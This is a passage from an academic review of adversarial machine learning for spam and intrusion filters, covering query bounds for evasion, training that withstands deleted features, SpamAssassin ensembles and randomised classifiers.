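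An attacker may not be able to send 9,000 test messages, let alone 261,000, without the provider noticing. Lowd and Meek did not try to minimise the number, however, and say that knowledge of the domain can reduce it considerably. Their filters also stayed the same throughout the search, and they leave open what happens when a filter is noisy or frequently retrained. On the other hand, they set both filters to flag 10% of legitimate mail, which is stricter than most users would tolerate (they think inconsistent labels inflate the figure). A provider that wanted fewer false positives would raise the threshold, and no spam message would then need more changes to get through than before.

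### When one class fills a convex region

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a ball is convex but a ring is not. A linear classifier with continuous features divides the space of possible items into two convex half-spaces. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the 2005 results to classifiers for which only one of the two regions has to be convex. These include anomaly detectors that accept everything within a sphere. PAYL's rule also qualifies, because the byte frequencies within a fixed weighted distance of the average form a convex region.

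The number of queries depends on which side is convex. Suppose the cost is again a weighted sum of the changes and there are D features. If the malicious region is convex, the attacker needs at most

L + (2⌈√L⌉ + 1) × 2D

queries. L is the number of halving steps it takes to narrow the initial range for the minimal cost down to the desired accuracy, and ⌈√L⌉ is its square root rounded up. With 1,000 features, an initial range whose upper end is 1,000 times its lower end, and a tolerance of 10%, L is 7 and the limit is about 14,000 queries. No method can manage with fewer than D queries in the worst case, so there is little room for improvement.

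If the legitimate region is convex, Nelson and colleagues use a randomised method that succeeds with high probability and takes on the order of D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. The difference arises because there is always a smallest change out of a convex malicious region that alters only one feature, as with a single linear classifier, while the smallest change into a convex legitimate region may alter many features together.

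The result also depends on how the attacker measures the size of a change to an item. If the measure is the straight-line distance between the original and the altered item, some convex malicious regions require exponentially many queries. With D features, finding a change within a factor of two of the smallest one that evades detection takes at least (4/3)^((D−2)/2) queries in the worst case, which is more than 10⁶² for 1,000 features. If the legitimate region is convex instead, the number of queries stays polynomial for this measure too.

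Reconstructing the boundary of a general convex region can also take exponentially many queries. Nelson and colleagues avoid this by searching for an item that passes and differs little from the one the attacker wants to send, which leaves most of the boundary unexplored. A designer therefore can't rely on a complicated boundary to keep an attacker from finding a way past it.

These attackers can submit any combination of feature values. A real attacker has to produce an e-mail or packet with those values, which Nelson and colleagues describe as generally difficult. The attacker also has to see the classifier's verdict. A spammer with a test account can do this, but an intruder does not normally learn whether an anomaly detector has raised an alarm.

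### The shape of an ensemble's blind spot

Nelson and colleagues list intersections of half-spaces among the regions they cover, though they did not write about ensembles. An ensemble that combines linear detectors with OR passes an item only if every detector passes it, so its legitimate region is an intersection of half-spaces. That region is convex because if two items lie inside every half-space, so does every point on the line between them.

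The bound of about D⁵ queries therefore applies to an OR ensemble of linear detectors. The attacker doesn't need to know which member raised the alarm, or how many members there are. Adding members may well force the attacker to change an attack more to evade detection, but finding the smallest change that works still takes a polynomial number of queries.

A polynomial number of queries can still be impractical. With 1,000 features, D⁵ is 10¹⁵, and that many queries would take more than 30 years at a million per second. But this is an upper limit for one general method, and an attacker who uses the straight edges of the region might need far fewer. It therefore doesn't prove that an OR ensemble is harder to probe than a single linear detector, for which 14,000 queries are enough.

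With AND, an item is malicious only if every member flags it. The malicious region is now the intersection, so the limit of about 14,000 queries applies if the attacker is minimizing a weighted sum of changes. The attacker only has to get past the member that requires the smallest change. Suppose one member flags items whose first feature exceeds 1 and another flags those whose second feature exceeds 1. If both features have a weight of 1, an attacker who starts with the item (3, 4) must change it by 2 to pass the first member, 3 to pass the second and 5 to pass both. Evading the AND ensemble therefore takes a change of 2, and evading the OR ensemble takes 5. If both members looked at the first feature, with thresholds of 1 and 0, passing them would take changes of 2 and 3 separately, but only 3 together.

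If the ensemble adds the scores of linear classifiers, the total is also a linear function of the features. An attacker who probes the ensemble is therefore probing an ordinary linear classifier, so the original results apply unchanged.

Under a majority vote, the legitimate and malicious regions can both be non-convex. Suppose three members each watch one feature and raise an alarm if it exceeds 1. The items (4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4) each set off one alarm and pass, but the point halfway between them, (2, 0, 2), sets off two and is flagged, so the legitimate region isn't convex. The items (1.5, 1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5, 1.5) each set off two alarms, but the point halfway between them, (0.75, 1.5, 0.75), sets off only one and passes, so the malicious region isn't convex either. The theorems don't cover this ensemble, but that isn't evidence that it is harder to evade, and an attacker still has to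 pass only two of the three members.

Yes/no features need separate treatment because they have no values between "present" and "absent". Lowd and Meek show that an attacker needs about one query per feature to work out a rule of the form "flag the item if any of these features is present". Such a rule is an OR ensemble in which each member tests one feature. If each member instead requires k features to be present together, as a signature might, the number of queries grows as nᵏ for n features, which is a billion for n = 1,000 and k = 3. Longer signatures therefore slow probing, but an attacker who can read the rules, as with Snort, doesn't need to probe.

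Stevens and Lowd (2013), in *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers*, later took up combined classifiers directly.

### Training for the loss of the best features

The results on queries assume a fixed classifier. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, asked how to train one that still works when some of its features disappear. Spammers may stop using a word, a camera may lose pixels, or a sensor may fail, and a classifier that relied heavily on the missing feature then starts to make errors. Nobody knows in advance which features will disappear, so Globerson and Roweis train the classifier for the worst case, in which an opponent deletes the K most useful features of each item.

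Deleting a feature means setting its value to zero. Let y be 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and let w be the weights of a linear classifier. The margin y w·x is positive when the classifier is right about x, and each feature contributes y wj xj to it. The opponent does the most damage by deleting the K largest contributions, which leaves a margin of

y w·x − s(x), where s(x) is the sum of the K largest values of y wj xj.

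Training then minimises the usual objective of a support vector machine, with this reduced margin in place of the ordinary one:

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yi w·xi + s(xi)).

The first term penalises large weights, the second penalises every training item whose reduced margin falls below 1, and C sets the balance between them.

Suppose a spam message contains five suspicious words, and two filters each flag any message whose word weights total more than 4.5. Filter A gives the words weights of 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and filter B gives each word 1.8. Both totals are 9, a margin of 4.5 above the threshold. The table shows the margin after the spammer deletes the words with the largest weights.

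| Filter | No deletions | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one dominant weight | 4.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| B, even weights | 4.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

It takes one deletion to get the message past filter A and three to get it past filter B. With K = 1, training would penalise filter A by 1.5 for this message and would not penalise filter B.

Spreading the weight evenly can make a filter less accurate, though. The first word may really be much better evidence of spam than the others. If a legitimate message contains three of the weaker words, filter A scores it 3 and lets it through, but filter B scores it 5.4 and blocks it.

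Finding the best weights means solving a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers can solve efficiently. But with 1,000 training items and 1,000 features, this one has on the order of a million variables, compared with about 2,000 for a standard support vector machine.

### Random deletions and worst-case deletions

Globerson and Roweis first tried the method on artificial data with 20 features, one of them much more informative than the rest. As that feature disappeared from more of the test items, a standard support vector machine made more errors, while the new method's error rate stayed roughly constant.

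They then trained classifiers to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits, using 50 images of each digit, and deleted up to 150 pixels from every test image. Here too the new method lost less accuracy. They also tested it on two spam collections, with 50 e-mails for training. On one, it did better than the standard machine even with no features deleted, and they suspect that the standard machine had over-fitted or that the mail had changed. On the other, its advantage lasted up to about 20 deleted features, after which neither method did better than always guessing the more common class.

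The digit and spam tests deleted features at random, not in the worst-case way that the method prepares for. Random deletion is milder, and for one pair of digits with 50 deleted pixels, error stopped falling once K reached about 25. Globerson and Roweis also chose K separately for each number of deletions, using held-out items that had lost as many features as the test items, a number that a designer facing a real spammer would have to guess.

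In *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, Dekel and Shamir (2008) included a test with targeted deletions. Each feature j has a value vj, which can represent its importance or the cost of obtaining it. The opponent knows the classifier completely and may delete any set of features whose values add up to at most a budget N. Dekel and Shamir want to keep low the share of items that the classifier misclassifies under at least one permitted deletion. This share is the adversarial risk when B(x) contains every version of x that the budget allows.

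Dekel and Shamir cap the size of each weight to encourage even weights. A penalty on the sum of squares, as in the standard support vector machine, can still leave most of the weight on one very good feature. A cap of 2 would have ruled out filter A in the example.

Listing every possible deletion as a separate condition would make training impractical. With 57 features and five deletions, each training item would need more than four million conditions. Dekel and Shamir replace them with a much smaller linear program, which gives the same solution when every vj is 0 or 1 and an approximation otherwise. They also prove that if the training set is large enough, the adversarial risk for new items is, with high probability, not much higher than the rate at which worst-case deletions would leave training items with too small a margin. This bound holds even though no features have been deleted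 from the training data.

In an illustrative test, they made 1,000 items with 20 ordinary features, flipped 20% of the labels, and added two features that repeated the correct answer. When they deleted one of the added features from the test items, neither their method nor a support vector machine made any errors. When they deleted both, the support vector machine's error rate was 47.7%, barely better than chance, and their method's was 22%, close to the best possible. But they had marked the two features as the most valuable in advance, by giving them a value of 10 in their method and the others a value of 1.

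In the more realistic test, on e-mails and on images of the digits 4 and 7, the opponent deleted the most useful features of each item, up to a set limit. Dekel and Shamir report that their methods clearly outperformed the support vector machine. With random deletions, their main method also outperformed Globerson and Roweis's method.

Neither method accounts for a spammer who adds innocent words, as the first two simulated spammers in the 2004 experiments did. Dekel and Shamir consider features that take on false values, but their opponent chooses only which features to corrupt. The new values are random, so their effects largely cancel out. If 100 features, each with a weight of at most 1, take independent random values between −1 and 1 that average zero, the chance that they lower the margin by more than 31 is at most 1%. An attacker who chose the values could lower it by up to 100.

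### What each analysis assumes about the attacker

| Analysis | What the attacker knows | What limits the changes | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | The whole filter | Their cost, compared with the gain from getting through | Change features |
| Lowd and Meek | The features and the verdict on each query | Their cost, which the attacker tries to minimise | Submit any item and change any feature |
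| Nelson and colleagues | The features, the kind of classifier and the verdict on each query | Their cost, which the attacker tries to minimise | Submit any item and change any continuous feature |
| Globerson and Roweis | The weights | At most K deletions per item | Set features to zero |
| Dekel and Shamir | The whole classifier | A budget for the total value of the features | Set features to zero, or replace them with random noise |

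The two query analyses measure how hard it is to find a disguise that needs few changes, while the deletion methods are meant to make every disguise need many. A classifier can do well by one of these standards and badly by the other. An attacker needs some queries to explore Filter A, but can evade it with one deletion. Evading Filter B takes three deletions, which an attacker can find with a polynomial number of queries.

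None of these papers was designed to study ensembles. The conclusions about OR, AND and majority votes follow from the shapes of the regions, without experiments on combined classifiers. The even weights came from changing how a single classifier learns, though bagging might also produce them. In their tests with targeted deletions, Dekel and Shamir did average several classifiers, each trained on a different part of the data, but only because training on all the data at once took too much computation. They considered the averaging a handicap and expected better results with less of it.

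## SpamAssassin with more tests, and with its tests split up

In 2009, Biggio, Fumera and Roli examined whether two ways of building an ensemble, both already used by security engineers, make a filter harder to evade. The first is to keep adding classifiers that use new features. The second is to divide a fixed set of features among several classifiers instead of giving them all to one. They analysed both in the chapter *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* and returned to the second in a shorter conference paper. All their experiments used SpamAssassin.

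### How SpamAssassin scores a message

SpamAssassin's tests examine the headers and text of an e-mail, look up its source in blocklists and consult shared databases of spam. SpamAssassin also includes a text classifier that learns from example messages. It divides the classifier's output, which runs from 0 to 1, into nine intervals and has a test for each. A message counts as spam if the scores of the tests it triggers add up to at least 5. In *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the developers describe this default threshold as "quite aggressive" and suitable for a single user.

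The 2009 experiments used SpamAssassin versions 3.2.4 and 3.2.5. The latest full release on the project's home page, *The #1 Enterprise Open-Source Spam Filter*, is version 4.0.2, from August 2025, and Debian's *spamassassin* page lists a release candidate for 4.0.3. The scoring method and the default threshold are still the same.

*How are the scores assigned?* explains that the developers use a perceptron (a simple trainable linear classifier) to fit the scores together, keeping both kinds of error low. In an older *SpamAssassin score file*, they aimed for about one false positive in 2,500 legitimate messages at a threshold of 5. With the text classifier and online lookups switched on, some typical test scores in that file are 2.577 for DEAR_FRIEND, 1.232 for MONEY_BACK and 2.699 for GUARANTEED_100_PERCENT. A few tests have negative scores, which count in a message's favour.

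If a message satisfies these three tests and no others, it scores 6.5 and SpamAssassin flags it. The scores are public, so a spammer can calculate a message's total before sending it. An operator could hide them by randomising the weights, a defence that Biggio and colleagues had proposed a year earlier.

### What a new test does in the game

For the first analysis, Biggio and colleagues put an ensemble into the game between filter and spammer. The filter moves by adding members and leaves the old scores and the threshold t as they are. The spammer then looks for the best reply. If member i gives the message x a score of si(x), changing x into x′ costs

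W(x, x′) = Σ |si(x) − si(x′)|.

Lowering the score by one point therefore takes one unit of effort, whichever member the point comes from. The minimum effort needed to disguise a spam message successfully is its total score minus the threshold t (or slightly more, because a total of exactly t still counts as spam).

The cost of evasion for the message that scores 6.5 is 1.5. If the operator adds a test worth 2 points and the message satisfies it, the score rises to 8.5 and the cost of evasion to 3.5. A spammer who gains 3 from getting the message through would have disguised it before, but now the cost exceeds the gain.

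The new test can also catch messages that the spammer has already disguised. A message brought down from 6.5 to 4.9 passes the old filter. If it also triggers the new test, its score rises to 6.9 and the filter catches it despite the spammer's 1.6-point reduction.

### From 119 tests to 619

The experiment used the TREC 2007 collection, which contains 75,419 e-mails, 50,199 of them spam, that one server received between April and July 2007. Biggio and colleagues trained the text classifier on the first 10,000 messages and used the other 65,419 for the experiment. They found 619 SpamAssassin tests that at least one message in the collection satisfied, and divided them into six groups, the first with 119 and the others with 100 each.

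Biggio and colleagues put the nine tests of the text classifier in the first group and added the other tests in alphabetical order. They used alphabetical order because the documentation doesn't say in what order the developers had introduced the tests, which would have been the natural order to follow.

The filter gained 1 for each correct decision and lost 1 for each missed spam message and 10 for each blocked legitimate one. (The formula in the chapter has the two penalties the wrong way round.) The spammer gained either 1 or 5 for each spam message that got through. At each stage, Biggio and colleagues calculated the results for three kinds of spammer:

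- one who sent every message unaltered;
- one who used the best disguise against the previous, smaller set of tests;
- one who used the best disguise against the current set.

With unaltered spam, the filter's average utility rose as the number of tests grew, except between 419 and 519 tests. It also rose against a spammer who adapted fully, though from a lower level. As tests were added, the spammer's advantage from adapting tended to shrink, and fewer and fewer messages were worth disguising.

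When the spammer was one step behind, the filter's utility was very close to its value with unaltered spam, so the new tests caught most of the messages that had evaded the old ones. Once the filter had more than 319 tests, this spammer would have done better not to disguise anything, presumably because most of the disguises took effort and no longer worked.

### How much the cost assumption decides

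These results depend heavily on the assumption that lowering a score by one point uses up one unit of the spammer's gain. If the spammer can lower a score by any amount, a gain of G gets every message that scores less than 5 + G through the filter. The attack therefore has the same effect on spam as raising the filter's threshold from 5 to 6 for a gain of 1, or to 10 for a gain of 5. The experiment amounts to counting how many spam messages score above 6 or 10 as tests are added. That number is almost bound to rise, because most tests have positive scores and respond mainly to spam.

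Under the same assumption, the operator can make the filter harder to evade without adding any tests. If the operator lowers the threshold from 5 to 3, the spammer must cut the 6.5-point message's score by 3.5 points instead of 1.5. If the operator instead doubles every score and leaves the threshold at 5, the spammer must cut 8 points, although the phrases to remove are the same.

A real spammer's effort goes into changing the message. In the 6.5-point example, writing "Hello" instead of "Dear Friend" is enough because it lowers the score to 3.9. Suppose the new 2-point test looks for something unrelated, such as a forged header. Removing "Dear Friend" now leaves 5.9 points, so the spammer has to make a second change. But if the new test looks for another phrase containing the word "friend", the same rewording may avoid both tests, so one change is still enough. The cost formula gives 3.5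 in both cases.

As with new rules in Snort, the value of a new test depends on whether it responds to something the spammer would not have changed anyway. The experiment could not measure this because nobody rewrote any e-mails. Biggio and colleagues changed the tests' outputs directly and assumed that the spammer could achieve any outputs. They describe this assumption as entirely in the spammer's favour. It does favour the spammer by allowing any outputs, but counting each test as a separate change overstates the spammer's effort if one edit can stop several tests from firing.

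For the spammer who was one step behind, the simulated disguise changed only the outputs of the old tests, so the new tests apparently responded as they would have to the original message. If the spammer had really removed a suspicious link to get past the old tests, some of the new tests might have found nothing either.

### Legitimate mail under a fixed threshold

If the old scores and the threshold stay fixed, adding tests with positive scores can increase the number of false positives but cannot reduce it, because such tests never lower a legitimate message's total. For example, an advertisement from a real shop that mentions "money back" and "100% guaranteed" scores 3.9 and passes. If it also satisfies a new test worth 2 points, it scores 5.9 and the filter blocks it.

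Biggio and colleagues argue that well-trained new members would seldom push legitimate mail over the threshold, and that new members with negative scores could even correct some false positives. Both are possible, but the published results combine the two kinds of error in a single utility. With the penalties they used, each additional spam message caught adds 2 to the filter's total, and each additional legitimate message blocked subtracts 11. The utility can therefore rise even when the filter blocks more legitimate mail, as long as it catches more than 5.5 additional spam messages for each additional false positive. The chapter doesn't explain the drop between 419 and 519 tests. The added tests may have blocked too much legitimate mail, or some may have had negative scores that let spam through.

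SpamAssassin itself once had a test that raised nearly all scores. In January 2010, the developers warned that a rule in versions 3.2.0 to 3.2.5 would respond to most mail dated 2010 or later and add up to 3.6 points. The shop's advertisement would have gone from 3.9 to 7.5. The spam message would have gone from 6.5 to 10.1, and the cost of evasion from 1.5 to 5.1. By the chapter's measure, this fault made SpamAssassin much harder to evade, though it did nothing to distinguish spam from legitimate mail. (It did not affect the 2009 experiments, whose e-mails were from 2007.)

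In normal operation, the developers limit this problem by fitting the scores jointly. A message that the text classifier rates as almost certainly spam will usually satisfy other tests too, so the fitting procedure can give that rating a lower score and avoid false positives. This is why the test for a spam probability of about 80% can have a higher score than the test for 99%.

Joint fitting also makes the early stages of the experiment hard to interpret. Biggio and colleagues probably used the default scores, which the developers had fitted for a filter with all its tests. With only 119 tests, those scores would add up to much less, while the threshold stayed at 5. Some of the improvement from 119 to 619 tests may therefore have come from restoring tests that the scores were fitted to work with. Separating that effect from the value of the new information would require refitting the scores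 at every stage and comparing the filters at the same false positive rate.

### The same features in separate members

The second analysis compares a single linear classifier with an ensemble that splits the same features among several linear classifiers and combines their outputs with OR. Each feature goes to only one classifier, and no feature counts as evidence that a message is legitimate.

Biggio and colleagues chose OR because adding the members' scores would only have produced another linear classifier, and because OR keeps the number of missed spam messages low.

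Suppose five features have weights of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and a single classifier flags any total of 5 or more. A message with all five features scores 8. Removing the heavy feature lowers the score to 4, so the spammer needs only one change to evade the classifier. Suppose instead that the features are split between two classifiers, one with the heavy feature and a threshold of 4, and the other with the four light features and a threshold of 3. The spammer now needs three changes, because he has to remove the heavy feature to pass the first classifier and two light ones to pass the second.

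After the split, a legitimate message that contains only the heavy feature is blocked, though it used to pass. The split is also unnecessary in this example. Together, the two members flag a message if it contains the heavy feature or at least three light ones, and a single classifier with the original weights and a threshold of 3 flags exactly the same messages.

| Classifier | Changes needed if all five features are present | Heavy feature alone | Heavy feature and one light | Three light features |
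|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, weights 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, threshold 5 | 1 | Passes | Flagged | Passes |
| Two members joined by OR | 3 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Single, same weights, threshold 3 | 3 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Single, all weights 1, threshold 3 | 3 | Passes | Passes | Flagged |

In this example, the entire gain from splitting comes from the lower thresholds. The last row shows that equal weights can also make three changes necessary, without blocking the legitimate message that has only the heavy feature. But the equal-weight classifier misses spam with the heavy feature and one light one, which the original caught.

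Other splits produce decisions that no single linear classifier can reproduce. Suppose one member flags messages with both features a and b, and the other flags messages with both c and d. The ensemble passes a message with only a and c, and one with only b and d. To match these decisions, a single classifier with threshold t must give a and b weights that total at least t, and do the same for c and d, so the four weights total at least 2t. But it must also give a and c weights that total less than t, and do the same for b and d, so the four weights total less than 2t, which is a contradiction.

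Even so, an attacker needs only two changes to get a message with all four features past this ensemble, the same number as for a single classifier with weights of 1 and a threshold of 3. But the ensemble also catches messages with only a and b or only c and d, which the single classifier misses.

### When splitting makes evasion easier

With equal weights, it is easy to see when splitting helps. Suppose a message has k features, each with a weight of 1. A single classifier with threshold t requires k − t + 1 changes. If N members with a threshold of u each all raise an alarm, the spammer needs

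k − N(u − 1)

changes. When all members raise an alarm, the ensemble is therefore harder to evade only if N(u − 1) is less than t − 1. Suppose t is 10 and there are two members. With u = 5, evading the ensemble takes one more change than evading the single classifier, but with u = 6 it takes one fewer.

The comparison is different if a message's suspicious features are concentrated in one member. Suppose a message has ten suspicious features, all in the same member, and u is 6. An attacker must make one change to evade the single classifier but five to evade the ensemble, because in the ensemble the other member's lack of evidence doesn't count in the message's favour.

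Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009), in *Multiple Classifier Systems for Adversarial Classification Tasks*, compared the two architectures mathematically. They assumed 300 features that occur independently, each in 25% of attacks and 15% of legitimate items. If P(k) is the probability that an attack has k features, the hardness of evasion of the single classifier is

Σ (k − t + 1) × P(k), summed over k from t to 300.

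For the ensemble, it is N times the same kind of sum, with 300/N features and threshold u. They chose the thresholds to minimise FP + FN/C, where FP and FN are the false positive and false negative rates, and C is how many times worse a false positive is than a false negative. They tried values of C from 1 to 100 and ensembles of two to five members.

They report that the single classifier was always more accurate without an attack but easier to evade, and that adding members made the ensemble less accurate and harder to evade. The formulas seem to give the opposite result for evasion. With C = 1, the threshold that minimises errors is about 60 for the single classifier and about 33 for each of two members. The average attack has 75 features, so evading the single classifier takes about 16 changes on average, and evading the ensemble takes about 12.

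The reason is that chance variation is relatively larger with half as many features. Each member needs a threshold above 30 to avoid too many false positives, and an attack can keep more of its features under two thresholds of 33 than under one threshold of 60. Because the features are independent and equally common, an attack's features also tend to divide evenly between the members, so the ensemble seldom benefits from a concentration in one member. The ensemble is also less accurate in this calculation, with FP and FN adding up to about 6%, compared with 3% for the single classifier.

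### Splitting SpamAssassin's tests

The real tests were very different from the 300 features in the model, and some were correlated. On the TREC collection, excluding the text classifier, the average test matched about 1% of spam and 0.03% of legitimate mail. There were about 540 such tests, so the average spam message matched roughly six and the average legitimate message fewer than 0.2. Members can therefore have low thresholds without flagging much legitimate mail, which may be why splitting worked better in practice than the formulas suggest.

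For the conference paper, Biggio and colleagues trained linear support vector machines on SpamAssassin's tests. They made the text classifier a separate member of the ensemble and divided the remaining tests at random among the other members. They set every classifier to a false positive rate below 1% and measured the results on 55,419 later e-mails. The last column shows the minimum number of tests, on average, that a spammer had to keep from triggering.

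| System | Legitimate mail flagged | Spam missed | Tests to silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 0.61% | 3.63% | 1.37 |
| Three members | 0.62% | 5.20% | 3.01 |
| Ten members | 0.97% | 5.69% | 3.25 |

The three-member ensemble more than doubled the hardness of evasion with practically the same false positive rate, but when nobody attacked, it missed 52 spam messages in a thousand instead of 36. Going from three members to ten increased the hardness of evasion by only 0.24 tests and raised false positives by more than half. A spammer only has to evade the members that would flag the message, and a message that satisfies about six tests may leave several of the ten members without any evidence.

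The chapter's experiment was similar and used ensembles of three and eleven members. Biggio and colleagues repeated it five times, training each time on 2,000 randomly chosen e-mails. To keep false positives down, they treated a false positive as 100 times as bad as a missed spam message when tuning the single classifier, and as 1,000 times as bad when tuning the ensemble's members. They also discarded random splits that gave the ensemble a false positive rate above 1% on the training e-mails.

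When the spammer could keep at most one test from firing, the single classifier missed about 70% of spam, and the ensembles still missed between about 35% and 45%. These figures are the adversarial risk on spam with a limit of one change.

Without an attack, the ensembles missed slightly more spam and flagged slightly more legitimate mail. Biggio and colleagues call the loss of accuracy slight, but the ensembles did two to three times worse on the paper's own measure, which adds 100 times the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In the conference paper, the same measure was only about 4% worse with three members and 59% worse with ten.

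### The text classifier as a member of its own

The split gave the ensemble no new information, since both systems started from SpamAssassin's tests, although the ensemble used the text classifier's output directly instead of dividing it into nine intervals. In the chapter, the ensembles had more false positives, so lower thresholds may have contributed to the gain. Lower thresholds are a poor explanation for the three-member ensemble's gain in the conference paper. Lowering a single classifier's threshold would have caught more spam and blocked more legitimate mail, but this ensemble caught less spam and blocked about as much legitimate mail.

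A more likely explanation is that the split changed how much depended on the text classifier. According to Biggio and colleagues, its nine tests distinguished spam from legitimate mail much better than the others did. A single classifier trained on all the tests would probably give these nine large weights, like the heavy feature in the example, so silencing one of them would often be enough. In the ensemble, they affect only the text classifier's decision. If two other classifiers also flag the message, the spammer must silence at least one more test for each, making at least three in total, which agrees well with the average of 3.01.

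The assumption that every test is equally hard to evade is particularly doubtful for the text classifier. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer needed a median of 23 word changes to get past a different naive Bayes filter, whereas evading a test for "Dear Friend" takes one. Counting the text classifier as one test could understate the effort needed to evade each system, and by different amounts if one system gives the spammer an easier way around the classifier.

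A single classifier with more even weights might have been just as hard to evade. Globerson and Roweis had already published a method for training one, and the conference paper cites it, but neither 2009 paper includes such a classifier in its comparison. Including one would have shown how many of the three changes the spammer needed at a false positive rate of 0.6% were due to the OR rule, and how many were due to the filter no longer relying so heavily on one test.

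## Picking one classifier at random

The spammers in the 2009 experiments knew SpamAssassin's scores and could plan the best disguise before sending anything. In their 2008 paper, Biggio and colleagues asked what happens if the filter's operator withholds some of that information. The operator prepares many classifiers, picks one at random and does not reveal which. Only that classifier is used on messages, so any protection comes from the attacker's uncertainty, not from combining several outputs.

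### A boundary the spammer has to guess

Biggio and colleagues used the 2004 game between filter and spammer. In their example, a spammer gains 5 if a message gets through, and the filter uses one of two boundaries with equal probability. Changing the message enough to pass the looser boundary reduces the spammer's payoff by 3. Changing it enough to pass the stricter one, which also gets it past the looser one, reduces the payoff by 6. The table shows the spammer's expected payoff.

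| Spammer's choice | If the filter uses the looser boundary | If the filter uses the stricter boundary | If the spammer doesn't know which |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the message alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make the change that costs 3 | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Make the change that costs 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A spammer who knows that the filter uses the looser boundary evades it and gains 2. A spammer who doesn't know does best to leave the message unchanged, and the filter catches it under either boundary. In general, the uncertain spammer undervalues changes that would work and overvalues changes that would fail. Some spammers will therefore give up too early, and others will go to the trouble of disguising messages that the filter still catches.

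In this example, hiding the boundary protects the filter only if a delivered message is worth between 3 and 6 to the spammer. If it is worth 10, the change that costs 6 nets 4 whichever boundary the filter uses, while the change that costs 3 nets only 2 on average. The spammer therefore makes the larger change, and the message always gets through.

Within that range, a filter that always used the stricter boundary would deter the spammer as well as one that chose between the two boundaries at random. But it would block all legitimate e-mails that fall between the boundaries, while the random filter would block only half of them on average.

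### A hundred sets of weights for SpamAssassin

To test the idea on real e-mails, Biggio and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on the outputs of SpamAssassin's 619 tests. They trained it 100 times, each time on 1,000 e-mails drawn at random from the same 10,000, to get 100 sets of weights. The sample size was a compromise between making the filter hard to predict and keeping it accurate. The filter used one set of weights, and the spammer knew all 100 sets and knew that each was equally likely to be used. As in the 2009 experiment, the spammer gained 5 for each delivered message and could lower any test's score, losing an amount equal to the reduction.

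| What the spammer does | Spam missed | Legitimate mail flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sends every message unaltered | 0.97% | 0.69% |
| Disguises messages without knowing which set is in use | 11.21% | 0.69% |
| Disguises messages knowing which set is in use | 19.55% | 0.69% |

Hiding the choice of classifier prevented a little under half of the additional misses. The spammer still got more than eleven times as much spam through as when the spam was not disguised. For comparison, SpamAssassin's default scores missed 9.78% of unaltered spam but flagged only 0.15% of legitimate mail.

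The paper's error rates are safer to rely on than its average utilities. The filter's average utility is above 1 in three cases, although a correct decision is worth only 1 and an error has a negative value. The spammer's is exactly five times the share of spam missed, which seems to leave out the penalty for disguising messages.

Biggio and colleagues say their results probably understate the filter's performance, because a real spammer could only estimate the 100 sets of weights and their probabilities. But each player in the experiment moves only once. The operator draws one set of weights and keeps using it, so a spammer with a test account can send messages and learn from the verdicts. Each set of weights is an ordinary linear classifier, the kind of classifier that Lowd and Meek's attacker could probe with a manageable number of queries.

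The experiment also lacks a comparison with a single public filter that uses the average of the 100 sets. Averaging might have evened out the weights and made the filter harder to evade, even with nothing kept secret.

### Drawing again for every message

An operator can make probing harder by picking one classifier at random from a set for each message and using only its answer. Such a system is called a randomised ensemble. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) worked out how much this hides from an attacker.

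They first show that if the operator has an efficient method for learning a good classifier from examples, an attacker who has seen enough of a fixed classifier's verdicts can use the same method to copy it as accurately as desired. This accuracy is guaranteed only for inputs of the usual kind, so a copy that is accurate on ordinary mail may still be wrong about a crafted message.

A randomised ensemble limits how accurate the copy can be. Suppose the system draws the first of two members with probability p and the second otherwise, and the two disagree on a share Δ of ordinary inputs. The attacker's best copy then gives a different answer from the system with probability

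Δ × min(p, 1 − p).

This is largest when p is one half. If the members disagree on 6% of inputs, the copy is wrong 3% of the time.

Vorobeychik and Li then consider a targeted attack, in which the attacker picks one member and finds an input that fools it. They assume that this input also fools the other member with probability 1 − Δ. If the system draws the targeted member with probability p, the attack succeeds with probability

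p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ).

The attacker targets the classifier that the system picks more often, so the operator should pick the two classifiers with equal probability, even if one is much more accurate. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2.

Picking one of two classifiers at random is a weak defence if both are accurate. Two classifiers that each err on 3% of ordinary inputs can disagree on at most 6% of them, so the attack still succeeds at least 97% of the time. Their experiments with Enron e-mails showed a similar pattern for attempts to copy the classifier. They split the features between two classifiers and drew one at random for each message, which made copying much less accurate when the classifiers had little training data. With more data, the two became more alike and the advantage faded.

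The assumption about the second member is the weakest part of this calculation. The rate at which two classifiers disagree on ordinary mail is a poor guide to how often a message crafted against one fools the other. Vorobeychik and Li acknowledge that an attacker who knows both members and finds an input that fools both succeeds every time.

For indiscriminate attacks, which affect many inputs without targeting particular ones, they usually found it best to use the more accurate classifier every time. An operator can also randomise a single classifier's threshold. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, 2014) analysed this for network intrusion detection and found that randomising the threshold forces a rational attacker to design less efficient attacks and substantially lowers the detector's expected cost.

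### Can a mixture beat every fixed classifier?

Interest in random choice revived with neural networks that classify images. Pixel changes too small for a person to notice can make such a network misclassify a picture. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) concluded that no fixed classifier could be the best defence against all such changes.

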